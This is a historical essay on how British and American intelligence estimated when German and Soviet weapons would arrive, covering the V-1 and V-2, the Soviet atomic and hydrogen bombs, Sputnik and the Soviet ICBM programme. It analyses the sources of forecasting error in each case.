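British intelligence identified the V-1 more quickly, by linking launching sites in France to tests on the Baltic, as Collier describes in *The Flying Bomb*, another chapter of his history. In the summer of 1943 agents reported a winged missile that the Germans would launch by catapult, and one agent named the regiment that would fire it. In the autumn an agent described a building site at Bois Carré, near Abbeville. Photographs showed a concrete platform there pointing at London, beside three buildings shaped like skis lying on their sides.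 The British soon found dozens of these "ski sites".

British intelligence still had to show what the sites were for. Jones's staff had spent months watching a signals regiment that they expected the Germans to use to track test flights. In October they learned that one of its companies was following flying bombs launched from Peenemünde and nearby Zinnowitz. On 28 November a reconnaissance aircraft photographed both places. Zinnowitz had buildings like those at Bois Carré, and at Peenemünde a tiny aircraft sat on a ramp that pointed along the known line of the test shots.

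Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, still suspected in February 1944 that the French sites were a feint.

### Wreckage in Sweden and Poland

On 13 June 1944 a test rocket from Peenemünde went astray and landed near Malmö, in neutral Sweden. Two British intelligence officers examined the remains and found signs that the rocket burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, not hydrogen peroxide as the British had thought. The Polish resistance was also watching the rocket range at Blizna, where the Germans had moved most of their test launches after the Peenemünde raid. Its members collected rocket fragments before the Germans could reach them. The local resistance leader cycled about 200 miles with fragments and documents to meet an Allied aircraft, and reached Britain on 28 July. He reported that many of the rockets were bursting early.

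Prisoners and documents captured in Normandy revealed that the launching sites were only flat platforms set into a road. Jones re-examined the evidence, assuming that the rocket used liquid oxygen, and on 10 August he reported the correct weights. *The Long-Range Rocket*, Collier's chapter on 1944, adds that some proponents of the higher estimates disputed his figures until engineers at Farnborough reconstructed the Swedish rocket and confirmed them.

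The Allies could follow German missiles and aircraft more easily than the German atomic bomb project, because engineers have to test-fly such weapons many times, usually in the open, and some of the failures come down where other people can pick them up. The German physicists worked indoors, and the Allies learned how little the physicists had achieved only by capturing their papers at Strasbourg. But even with photographs, tracking reports and wreckage, the British took fourteen months from the first clear pictures of the rocket to get its weight right.

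### When the attacks would come

| Written | Source | Weapon | Expected attack | First attack on London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | Widespread belief, according to Jones | V-2 | Within a few weeks | 8 September 1944 |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones's section | V-2 | Within months if Hitler insisted; engineers would prefer 1944 or later | 8 September 1944 |
| December 1943 | Air Ministry | V-1 | Possibly February 1944 | 13 June 1944 |
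| 22 January 1944 | Chiefs of Staff | V-1 | Defences to be ready by 1 March, later mid-March | 13 June 1944 |
| 26 August 1944 | Air Staff | V-2 | First half of September | 8 September 1944 |
| 6 September 1944 | Vice-Chiefs of Staff | V-2 | No longer expected | 8 September 1944 |

The Germans were too optimistic about when their own weapons would be ready. In 1942 Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the rocket, promised Hitler that he would bombard London in the summer of 1943. The date then slipped to January 1944, to the spring and finally to September. The air force planned to start firing the V-1 in December 1943 but started six months late. Even a perfect copy of the German timetable in the summer of 1943 would therefore have given British intelligence dates that were months too early for both weapons.

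British bombing caused some of the delay. Jones thought the Peenemünde raid had delayed the rocket by several months, and Collier agrees that bombing helped to rule out an attack in early 1944. But by mid-March the Germans had tried to launch 57 rockets from Blizna, and only four had reached the target area. Technical faults would have prevented a rocket attack that spring even without the bombing.

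The dates for the V-1 in early 1944 were meant for planning, so they were closer to earliest possible dates than to best guesses. *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948) describes how they reached Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences. As the bombing of the ski sites went on, the Chiefs of Staff moved the expected date later, until it seemed the first attack might coincide with the Allied landing in France. The V-1 attacks began a week after the landing.

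The British had a good idea of the season in which the attack would begin, but they had no warning of the day. Hill recorded in The Gazette that the Air Ministry had expected to give him a month's notice and that he received none. The Germans had replaced the ski sites with simpler ones that were much harder to see. British interpreters had found 66 of these by 12 June, but an officer on the Allied air staff had already answered one warning by saying that his headquarters attached "little importance to the new sites".

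In late July 1944 Sandys warned that a V-2 attack might be imminent. Jones replied that this was still an open question, because launching troops would first have to move west and his sources would have noticed. He was right that they had not moved. On 26 August the Air Staff correctly predicted an attack in the first half of September. The last forecast, made after the Allied armies had advanced rapidly through France and Belgium, was the worst. On 6 September the Vice-Chiefs of Staff decided that London need no longer expect rockets.

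An intelligence officer at Hill's headquarters objected that the V-2 could reach London from the western Netherlands. Nobody had seen launching sites there, but such sites were inconspicuous and quick to build. Two days later a battery near The Hague fired the first rocket at London. It fell on Chiswick and killed three people.

### Jet aircraft

The Allies were more accurate about when German jets would arrive. The Messerschmitt Me 262, the main German jet fighter, first flew on jet power in July 1942. In February 1944 the British decrypted a call for highly qualified pilots to fly it and other advanced aircraft, according to Air War Publications' *Do 335, Ar 234 and Me 262 pilots wanted*. The historian Donald Baucom writes in *The Coming of the German Jets* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1987) that as the summer of 1944 approached, American intelligence was reporting that jets would soon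 appear in combat. American airmen first met them in late July. The Me 163, a rocket-powered fighter, also reached combat in mid-1944.

Britain had been flying its own jets since 1941 and the United States since 1942, which probably helped them assess German jets. Nobody had to be persuaded that a jet fighter was possible, and American commanders could test their prototypes against ordinary fighters to see what they would face. By contrast, British experts judged the V-2, a liquid-fuel rocket, by their experience of solid-fuel ones.

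The Americans knew roughly what the Me 262 could do but misjudged how Germany would use it. They expected the jets to attack their bomber formations, the obvious use and the one German fighter commanders wanted. But in the spring of 1944 Hitler was furious to discover that the aircraft could not carry bombs, and he ordered the air force to turn it into a bomber (Bradsher, 2014, *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944*). The Americans could hardly have foreseen that order. German factories produced 87 Me 262s in June and July, all as bombers.

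In January 1945 American intelligence estimated that Germany would build 125 to 150 Me 262 jets that month and 500 a month by June. James Doolittle, who commanded the American bombers in Britain, thought that by summer Germany would have enough jets to stop deep raids into its territory. Germany built more than 1,400 before the war ended, but many could not fly, so production figures overstated the danger. One unit went from 30 serviceable jets to three by the end of October 1944, mostly because of technical problems and pilot error, according to the National Archives. Still, the jets shot down 21 American bombers in the first eleven days of April 1945, almost as many as in all of March. Germany surrendered in May, before anyone could test Doolittle's forecast.

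## The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, before the earliest possible date in every official American estimate since 1946 and almost four years before the date analysts thought most probable. The analysts expected the bomb too late partly because they assumed that Soviet scientists were less capable than American ones. American scientists had expected a German bomb too early, having assumed that German scientists were at least as good as they were.

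### Twenty years, or never

Groves predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, and President Truman thought they would "never" build one. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces Groves's confidence to talks with American industrialists in May and June 1945. One of them, G. W. Read, worked for DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. He told Groves that DuPont had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, where Soviet mechanics let the machinery "pound itself to death". Read thought the Soviets would not live long enough to copy Hanford, even with the blueprints.

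Other executives gave shorter estimates when they met a government committee on 1 June. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with German help they could have one kind of enrichment plant fully running in as little as three years. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for another kind.

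These estimates were for building a plant, not a bomb, but the Soviets needed only one plant to succeed. Their first production reactor started in mid-1948, according to Wikipedia, three years after the meeting. Bucher had estimated the right interval, but for a different kind of plant. Carpenter was talking about the route the Soviets took, and his estimate was one or two years too long. Both were much closer than Groves, who still wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints when Japan surrendered.

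Houghton calls this mirror-imaging. Groves did base his method on his own programme, but he had a low opinion of Soviet industry and expected it to work much more slowly. The Americans had taken three years from the start of construction to a test, and he allowed the Soviets about 20.

### The official estimates

In October 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA the following year, estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Its analysts admitted that a ten-year forecast of Soviet weapons was "at best educated guesswork". From the end of 1947 a joint committee of the main intelligence agencies, chaired by the CIA, produced the estimates.

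| Written | Source | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | Central Intelligence Group | January 1950 | – |
| 15 December 1947 | Joint committee | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA memorandum to Truman | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Joint committee | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 with heavy water only | Mid-1953 |
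| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | – | Mid-1953 |

The CIA wrote the last of these three estimates three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. William Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, takes this as a sign that the CIA's estimating office had little contact with scientific intelligence.

Steury observes that the estimates became "more precise but less accurate". The middle of the 1946 range was a little over two years too late. By July 1948 the analysts had replaced the range with a best guess that was almost four years too late, and they had learned very little in between. The CIA told Truman that nothing received since December required it to change its argument, and that it still had to base its projections on American, British and Canadian experience. It did report that in the summer of 1947 the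 highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress". That is weak evidence that the bomb would come late, because an impatient leader can be unhappy with a programme that is going well.

Steury's description does not fit the earliest possible date, which was pushed back to 1951 in December 1947 and then brought forward again to mid-1950. Northrup and Rock, who wrote an internal history of how the Americans detected the test, report that a military intelligence chief had objected to the December estimate because he feared that such an optimistic finding would give readers a false sense of security and no incentive to act. His objection may help explain why the date came forward again, since the CIA had no new information that required the change.

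Some users of the estimates missed the change. When an American aircraft brought back the first radioactive traces of the test in September 1949, a chart at the Air Force's analysis centre still gave 1951 as the earliest possible date, 1953 as the most likely and 1955 as possible. The public heard similar dates. *Russia Cannot Make Atomic Bombs Until 1952, Is Claim*, a newspaper report from New York dated 1 August 1949, quoted the New York Times science correspondent, who attributed the forecast to "authoritative circles".

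In July 1948 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. This was two and a half years closer to the actual date than the American best guess, if the committee also meant it as a best guess, but about six months further off than the American estimate of the earliest possible date, if that was what the committee meant.

### Where the four years came from

The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was 46 months too late. Its earliest possible date was 10 months too late, and the analysts had added another 36 months to allow for setbacks.

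The analysts based the earliest date on the American timetable, in which the first test came 31 months after the first small reactor started, so they mainly needed to know when the Soviets had started their own small reactor. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* a general feeling among them that this had happened in mid- to late 1947. The Soviets had in fact started it on Christmas Day 1946.

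| Assumption | Resulting date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| American pace from December 1946, the true start | July 1949 | 1 month too early |
| American pace from June 1947 | January 1950 | 4 months too late |
| American pace from late 1947 | Mid-1950 | 10 months too late |
| Heavy-water reactors only | Mid-1951 | 22 months too late |
| American pace from late 1947, plus three years for delays | Mid-1953 | 46 months too late |

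The Soviets took 32 months to complete this stage and the Americans took 31, so the American timeline was a very good guide here, although Steury writes that American experience "did not offer a valid timeline" for the Soviet programme. The match was partly luck, because poorer ore and less industry slowed the Soviets, while stolen American secrets and the knowledge that a bomb would work helped them. The analysts' estimates would have been far more accurate if they had stuck to the American pace, so judging the Soviets by it cannot have caused most of the error.

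The American timetable gives a different answer when counted from 1945, the year Stalin decided to push for a bomb. An analyst who added the Americans' three years to that date would have predicted a Soviet bomb in 1948, a year too early. The Soviet programme was slower than the American one overall, and it lost the time before its first reactor started, probably in large part because uranium was short. The analysts had some basis for doubting Soviet resources, but they kept adding time for a delay that was mostly over by Christmas 1946.

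Allowing for delays is normally good practice, as in the invented case of Norland, where the earliest date assumed that nothing would go wrong. But the American figure of 31 months recorded what had happened, so it already included delays and false starts, some of which a follower could avoid. Adding 36 months to it made sense only if the Soviets would take more than twice as long as the Americans.

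### Uranium and calcium

The analysts expected delays chiefly because they thought the Soviets had too little uranium. The United States controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 per cent. The United States and Britain took control of the main foreign sources, and from April 1946 they restricted exports of equipment that could help process uranium. In March 1948 American analysts judged that equipment shortages had left Soviet atomic plants running close to capacity. Steury thinks this confidence in the blockade explains why the expected date of the first Soviet bomb slipped to 1953.

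The Americans had good evidence of the Soviet atomic program from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant told them that it had begun making metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. Very pure calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into the uranium metal used in reactors. By mid-January 1947 the Americans knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, while American firms made only three to five tons a year for all non-atomic purposes. A source inside the works later supplied papers for three wagonloads that left in July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German uranium specialists was working.

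Thirty tons of calcium was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal, so in June 1947 the analysts reasoned that the Soviets must be planning two large reactors to make plutonium. But they estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, too little for a project of that size. They trusted the ore estimate over the calcium figure and concluded that the Soviet programme was "not proceeding well".

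The analysts could just as well have concluded that the ore estimate was too low. It rested on prewar geological surveys, whereas the calcium figures came from current orders and shipments. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals, but the analysts had no direct evidence of them. According to the State Department, the analysts still believed in July 1949 that more than four-fifths of the uranium the Soviets mined each year came from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. They expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year.

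Lowenhaupt blames hubris. Steury offers a kinder explanation, that analysts who came from the sciences trusted hard data and were not used to reports from spies. Burr goes too far in writing that the CIA's office "failed to consider" the calcium. The analysts discussed it at length in June 1947 and were still comparing the two measurements two years later. By then the stock of purified calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the analysts kept to the ore estimate, which allowed for 850 tons and at most 1,320.

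Even if the ore estimate had been right, it was a poor reason to expect a late first bomb. The 514 tons of oxide contained more than 400 tons of uranium, and Lowenhaupt puts the first load for two Hanford-type reactors at about 200 tons. By the analysts' own figures, the Soviets already had enough uranium in June 1947 to begin making plutonium, if they could refine it and finish a reactor. A shortage of ore would limit how many bombs they could build much more than it would delay the first. The analysts partly followed this logic in the CIA's memorandum of July 1948. After raising their estimate of Soviet reserves, they increased the number of bombs they expected by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 or 50 if it came in 1950, but they still thought the first would probably come in 1953.

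The orders to Bitterfeld also contained a clue to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent purity requirements based on theory, and in February 1947, when they had a working reactor to learn from, they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts noticed the change but thought the Soviets had been experimenting with a partial mock-up about a tenth of the size. That was reasonable given the thin evidence, but it put their estimate of Soviet progress about six months behind. If they had suspected a working reactor, they could have used the American timetable to arrive at a date of summer 1949.

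### The wrong kind of reactor

The evidence of heavy-water production behind the mid-1951 date was correct but misleading. American intelligence had learned more about Soviet work on heavy water than on graphite, and the analysts did not know that the Soviets had chosen graphite for the reactor that would make the plutonium for their first bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

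Analysts could also have used the calcium orders to correct this mistake. Uranium for a graphite reactor has to be exceptionally pure, while a heavy-water reactor can tolerate more impurities, and the Soviets were asking Bitterfeld for calcium pure enough to make uranium for a graphite reactor. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody inferred the reactor type from this. He suspects that the analysts were thinking of their own country, where scientists had learned to make very pure uranium and then used it in both kinds of reactor. On this technical question, the analysts did anchor on the American programme. The mistake helped to keep the mid-1951 date under consideration, but it cannot explain why the best guess was 1953.

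### Other explanations

Houghton attributes much of the intelligence failure to the CIA's badly run estimating office and the break-up of Groves's wartime organisation. Groves's foreign intelligence staff did not move to the Central Intelligence Group until early 1947, after months of argument over who should have them. The new Atomic Energy Commission then set up its own intelligence division, which withheld information even when the CIA asked for it. Wallace Brode, the chemist in charge of the CIA's scientific branch, could not make other agencies share their information. An internal critic reported in January 1948 that the Army considered working with the CIA "to be largely a waste of time". None of the roughly 80 estimates the estimating office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt only with atomic energy.

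This disorder would explain a slow or careless estimate better than one that was wrong in a particular direction. The joint committee that settled on mid-1953 included the Atomic Energy Commission, the State Department and the armed services, and its members also had the calcium reports. A better-run office might have collected more intelligence, but it would have had no obvious reason to doubt the ore estimate.

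Poor collection has a similar weakness as an explanation. In SpyCast's *From Ivory Tower to Iron Curtain* (2026), the political scientist Peter Grace points out that the CIA had no source inside the Kremlin and little other information. Soviet security was tight. In 1946 a German physicist, Adolf Krebs, could still visit Elektrostal for a job interview, return to Germany and tell the Americans what he had learned, but after several such defections the Soviets stopped telling East Germans anything about the work.

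Western analysts resorted to studying the letters the German scientists sent home. In one case, British analysts compared the weather a group described with Soviet weather charts, then narrowed the search using a colleague's account of his train journey. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* records that in 1951 they placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym in the Urals, near the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first bomb. A report of that reactor in 1948 would have greatly changed the estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

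Knowing so little about Soviet progress should have made the analysts' estimate less precise without making it later. It gave them no good reason to call mid-1950 only "remotely possible", so something else must have persuaded them that the unknown part of the programme was going badly.

A low opinion of Soviet science and industry better explains the direction of the error. Groves, Read and Truman made this opinion plain in their remarks, and in 1949 Truman wondered how "those Asiatics" had built a bomb. The official papers were more polite, and it is harder to show how much prejudice contributed to their three-year allowance for delays. But the analysts read ambiguous evidence the same way each time. They took large calcium orders as a sign of a plan the Soviets could not carry out, and the leadership's impatience as a sign of failure.

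Better evidence about Soviet physicists was available in Washington, in the Soviet scientific journals at the Library of Congress. Two RAND Corporation researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, later worked through these journals and found that competent Soviet physicists had been contributing to the field since the 1920s and had reacted to the discovery of fission as excitedly as anyone else. Time magazine reported that the Soviets had begun atomic work at about the same time as the Americans. The analysts could not have worked out a date from the journals, but reading them would have made a long Soviet delay look less likely.

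Steury thinks the analysts should also have paid more attention to the Germans working for the Soviets. Nikolaus Riehl, who ran the German uranium team at Elektrostal, was a good reason for concern, because he knew how to make uranium metal on an industrial scale and the analysts knew where he was. Steury's own reason is weaker. He says that Werner Heisenberg, whom the Americans had captured, had been on the verge of building a bomb, which greatly exaggerates the progress of Heisenberg's group. They had not even built a working reactor.

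### How much time the spies saved

Soviet agents had also penetrated the Manhattan Project. The most important agent in Burr's account is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the British arrested early in 1950. Stalin had known about the Allied work on a bomb since about September 1941, according to Grace, and showed no surprise when Truman hinted at the new weapon in July 1945.

Until at least July 1950, the CIA's analysts did not think the Soviets had gained anything from this spying. They reasoned that a shortage of high-grade ore would cancel out any advantage from stolen secrets. Even if ore was scarce, this was a poor argument, because knowing which methods work can save a country from wasting uranium on ones that do not.

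Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, says that intelligence on the American project saved the Soviets a year or two. Nobody knows how long they would have taken without it, but if the figure is right, they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's earliest possible date of mid-1950 would then have been correct, and the British date of January 1951 would have been close. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two or three years too late.

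The analysts can be partly excused because they could not have known exactly what Fuchs had handed over, and without his help the Soviets might well have taken longer than the earliest estimate allowed. But an arrival estimate should predict when a rival will have the weapon by any means, including theft. The analysts had considered the possibility of theft and dismissed it. They could have given one date for a Soviet programme working alone and an earlier one for a programme with access to American designs, much as they gave separate dates for heavy water and graphite.

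The Soviets also benefited from public information. In 1945 the United States published an official account of how it developed the bomb, and Hiroshima had already shown that one could be built. Even an analyst certain that no secrets had leaked had good reason to expect a second country to make fewer false starts than the Americans, who had pursued four production methods at once.

### "A few months"

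On 17 October 1949 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, defended the estimates before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He said the agency had made an "error of a few months" and had not been taken by surprise. The size of the error was roughly right for the earliest possible date in the estimates, which was off by ten months, but Hillenkoetter was treating that date as the forecast. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the committee, then read out the estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

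The CIA had told Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only remotely possible, so a reader who took the estimate seriously would have been very surprised by one in August 1949. Hillenkoetter's defence would have been fair if the CIA had presented mid-1950 as a date to prepare for.

Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield was more sympathetic and said nobody could order intelligence out of Russia the way they ordered groceries. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have stumbled on the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter answered by praising Soviet science, which his agency had rated much lower before the test.

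Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, had been blunter in private, telling Hillenkoetter on 29 September that conventional intelligence had failed almost totally to estimate Soviet progress. He blamed the practice of calculating Soviet uranium supplies from geology alone. Hillenkoetter left late in 1950, after the agency had also failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean War. His successor, Walter Bedell Smith, the general who had asked about the German bomb in 1944, broke up the estimating office and created a new one that worked only on long-range forecasts.

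## The Soviet hydrogen bomb, satellite and intercontinental missile, 1950–1961

In the 1950s American analysts had to estimate when the Soviet Union would test a hydrogen bomb, launch a satellite and have an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. They had no firm evidence of a hydrogen bomb programme until the first test, but they estimated the dates of the satellite and the first ready-to-use missiles fairly accurately. Their biggest mistake was overestimating how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. In December 1957 they thought it could have up to 500 by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

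### The estimates after 1949

The analysts had expected no Soviet bomb before mid-1950, but by August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs it could use against the United States. The historian Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* says the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. In November 1950 the agencies projected 245 bombs by mid-1954. In June 1953 they lowered the projection to 200, with a possible range of 135 to 400 (CIA, 1953). The top of the range was double the estimate and the bottom only a third below it, so the agencies allowed more room for a larger stockpile than for a smaller one.

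The surprise also affected judgements of Soviet intent. In April 1950 the CIA argued that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. State Department and military intelligence officers all dissented, and by 9 June the CIA had yielded to pressure. The Korean War, which alarmed Washington much more, began 16 days later. In a separate series of papers, analysts described the worst the Soviets could do, usually a year and a half to two years ahead. Garthoff points out that the predicted year of danger kept moving later.

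The analysts did learn from their mistakes of 1949 on technical questions. In July 1949 they had expected the uranium deposits in Saxony to run out in about a year. In February 1954 the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* estimated that East Germany alone had supplied enough ore for 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal. The ore was so poor that the analysts thought only "a vast amount of hand sorting" could explain the output. They also accepted that Soviet methods often differed from American, British and Canadian ones.

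### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which can release far more energy than fission alone. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. In June 1953 the CIA and the other intelligence agencies wrote that they had no evidence the Soviet Union was developing such weapons. They thought the Soviets might test thermonuclear reactions by mid-1953 using information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but considered a full-scale device based on that information "very unlikely" before mid-1954. They thought independent Soviet research might also lead to tests by mid-1954. This estimate improved on the CIA's position three years earlier, when it had denied that spying had saved the Soviets any time.

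On 8 August 1953 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, claimed that his country had a hydrogen bomb too. The next day the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) carried a response from the intelligence agencies' joint atomic energy committee, which thought the Soviets could test a device involving a thermonuclear reaction "at any time". But the committee had no evidence of a high-priority effort, and suggested that Malenkov's claim might be pure propaganda. The Soviets tested such a device on 12 August.

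The timing of the Soviet test shocked American officials, according to the Wilson Center, which quotes CIA historians as saying that it came "a scant nine months" after the American test. That comparison overstates the Soviet achievement. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a note that published data on the Soviet tests, supports the physicist Herbert York's finding that the device was "not a superbomb" and had a substantially lower yield. By February 1954, American analysts similarly thought that the thermonuclear reactions had mainly boosted the fission explosion, giving a yield of up to about a million tons of TNT.

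The August 1953 test came within weeks of the date the June estimate had given for a test of thermonuclear reactions, but about ten months before the agencies thought a full-scale hydrogen bomb at all likely. Whether the estimate was right depends on which of these the test is counted as. The first fits the estimate's wording better, because the Soviets did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the type that makes very large yields practical, until late 1955. But the analysts still gave too much weight to the lack of evidence. They had few sources inside the Soviet programme, so they would probably have heard little even if it had top priority.

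The analysts did better on the larger bomb. In May 1955, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* warned that the Soviets could have weapons of 10 million tons or more by mid-1956, even though their 1954 tests had shown no further progress on large yields. The two-stage test took place about half a year later, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The National Security Archive has published an eyewitness account of the explosion that the CIA obtained in a secret interview.

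### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. American intelligence had been estimating the date of such a launch for three years.

| Written | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Richard Bissell, CIA | Either country could almost certainly launch a small satellite within three years |
| December 1955 | National Intelligence Estimate | Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958 |
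| January 1956 | CIA scientific office | Late 1956 or early 1957 possible if the Soviets spared no effort |
| October 1956 | CIA scientific office | Soviets could launch in early 1957 |
| March 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate | Soviets could launch in 1957 |
| 5 July 1957 | Allen Dulles, CIA director | Too little evidence to say when a launch was probable |
| 17 July 1957 | Soviet scientist, in a CIA report | September or October 1957 |
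| 30 September 1957 | Soviet scientist, in a CIA report | Satellite still undergoing tests |

The Soviets had been open about their general plans. In April 1955 they announced a commission on interplanetary travel, which the CIA already knew about. That summer the American and Soviet governments both said they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific research that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In 1956 Soviet scientists said they were planning 12 to 14 satellites. Soviet delegates at a conference were asked whether Moscow would announce the launch date, and replied that American radar would detect the satellite within minutes.

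It was hard to infer a launch date from these statements. In April 1956 the CIA reported that Leonid Sedov, whom it believed to be the programme's lead scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready in time. Its staff could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. A year later, new information suggested that the Soviets were preparing a launch, but the analysts could not tell whether it would be a satellite or an ICBM test, since the Soviets could use the same rocket for both. In May, Dulles showed President Dwight Eisenhower evidence from the U-2 spy plane of a second missile range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. The analysts had expected the satellite to go up from the older range at Kapustin Yar, but it went up from Tyuratam.

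Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA's scientific intelligence collection unit, later said that by May 1957 the unit knew Sputnik would be launched between 20 September and 4 October. In her account, Colonel Jack White, who headed the scientific office's missile division, refused to circulate the information because he did not believe what the Soviets said. Page won a case of champagne from him by betting on the launch. The CIA did receive good reports, but her memory of the exact dates is doubtful. The earliest known report to predict a launch in September or October is from July, and the period she remembered ends on the day of the launch.

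In 1958 an internal CIA review admitted that the agencies had said only that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, and "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". This is a little harsh, because the analysts had also written in March 1957 that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first. Together, the two judgements gave readers good reason to expect a launch that year. A better criticism comes from the CIA's own post-mortem, which found that the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Herbert Scoville, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, later called it a case where "we guessed right, but still did not succeed".

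### Why a predicted launch caused a shock

Most Americans had never seen the estimates. The CIA had briefed the president, his advisers and a few senior members of Congress, but the satellite estimate does not appear in its records of eight missile briefings to congressional committees in 1956 and 1957. One congressman accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch".

The CIA had foreseen the public reaction as well as the launch. Bissell urged in 1954 that the United States launch a satellite first for prestige, and in May 1955 the National Security Council endorsed a policy paper that made the same point. Eisenhower still chose Vanguard, a new rocket, over an Army proposal that might have been ready a year sooner. He wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles and did not see the launch as a race, so a more exact forecast of the Soviet launch date would probably not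 have changed his mind.

Sputnik also gave people reason to believe the Soviets had an ICBM. When Moscow announced on 26 August 1957 that it had tested one, the CIA's deputy director told Congress he could neither confirm nor deny it. Six weeks later, anyone with a suitable radio could hear a Soviet satellite passing overhead. Eisenhower said on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but he kept the U-2 photographs secret, so he could not show the public why he was calm.

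### The missile gap

Between October 1954 and March 1957 the agencies consistently estimated that the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. Garthoff puts the actual date at 1961, although the Soviets then had fewer than the ten launchers the agencies required to count a force as ready. After the first successful test flight, on 21 August 1957, and the launch of Sputnik, the agencies changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959, which was two or three years too early. The new evidence was good evidence that the rocket could fly, but it gave little indication of how soon the Soviets would deploy it.

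The error in the numbers was much larger.

| Written | Source | ICBMs expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agreed estimate | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Agreed estimate | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
| December 1960 | Air Force | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Agreed estimate | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |

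The analysts knew little about Soviet missile production, so they assumed that the Soviets would build ICBMs as fast as they could. But Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful of the bulky first model, the SS-6, and wait for a better one. The number deployed depended on Soviet intentions, which the analysts could not infer even from a correct date for the first missile.

Analysts disagreed about why the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force analysts concluded that the missile worked and that deployment was under way. Analysts in the CIA, Army and Navy thought, correctly, that the Soviets had run into problems. But the CIA still gave high estimates of the number of missiles, and only the Army and Navy were consistently closer to the truth. The services' interests may have influenced their estimates. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large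 Soviet missile force, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. The Army and Navy's more accurate estimates therefore do not prove that they reasoned better.

Satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961 by showing how few missiles the Soviets had deployed. The agencies had earlier made a similar mistake about bombers. From 1955 to 1957 they projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. U-2 photographs of aircraft factories helped the CIA lower the estimate by 1958.

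### Did the analysts overcorrect?

Analysts' dates for new Soviet weapons mostly did not become too early in the years after the failure of 1949, which suggests that the failure had not made them too quick to expect such weapons. The 1953 estimate of the hydrogen bomb was either about right or too late, and the ICBM dates were about right until late 1957. The ICBM dates became too early only after Sputnik, which is a more likely cause than a mistake made eight years before.

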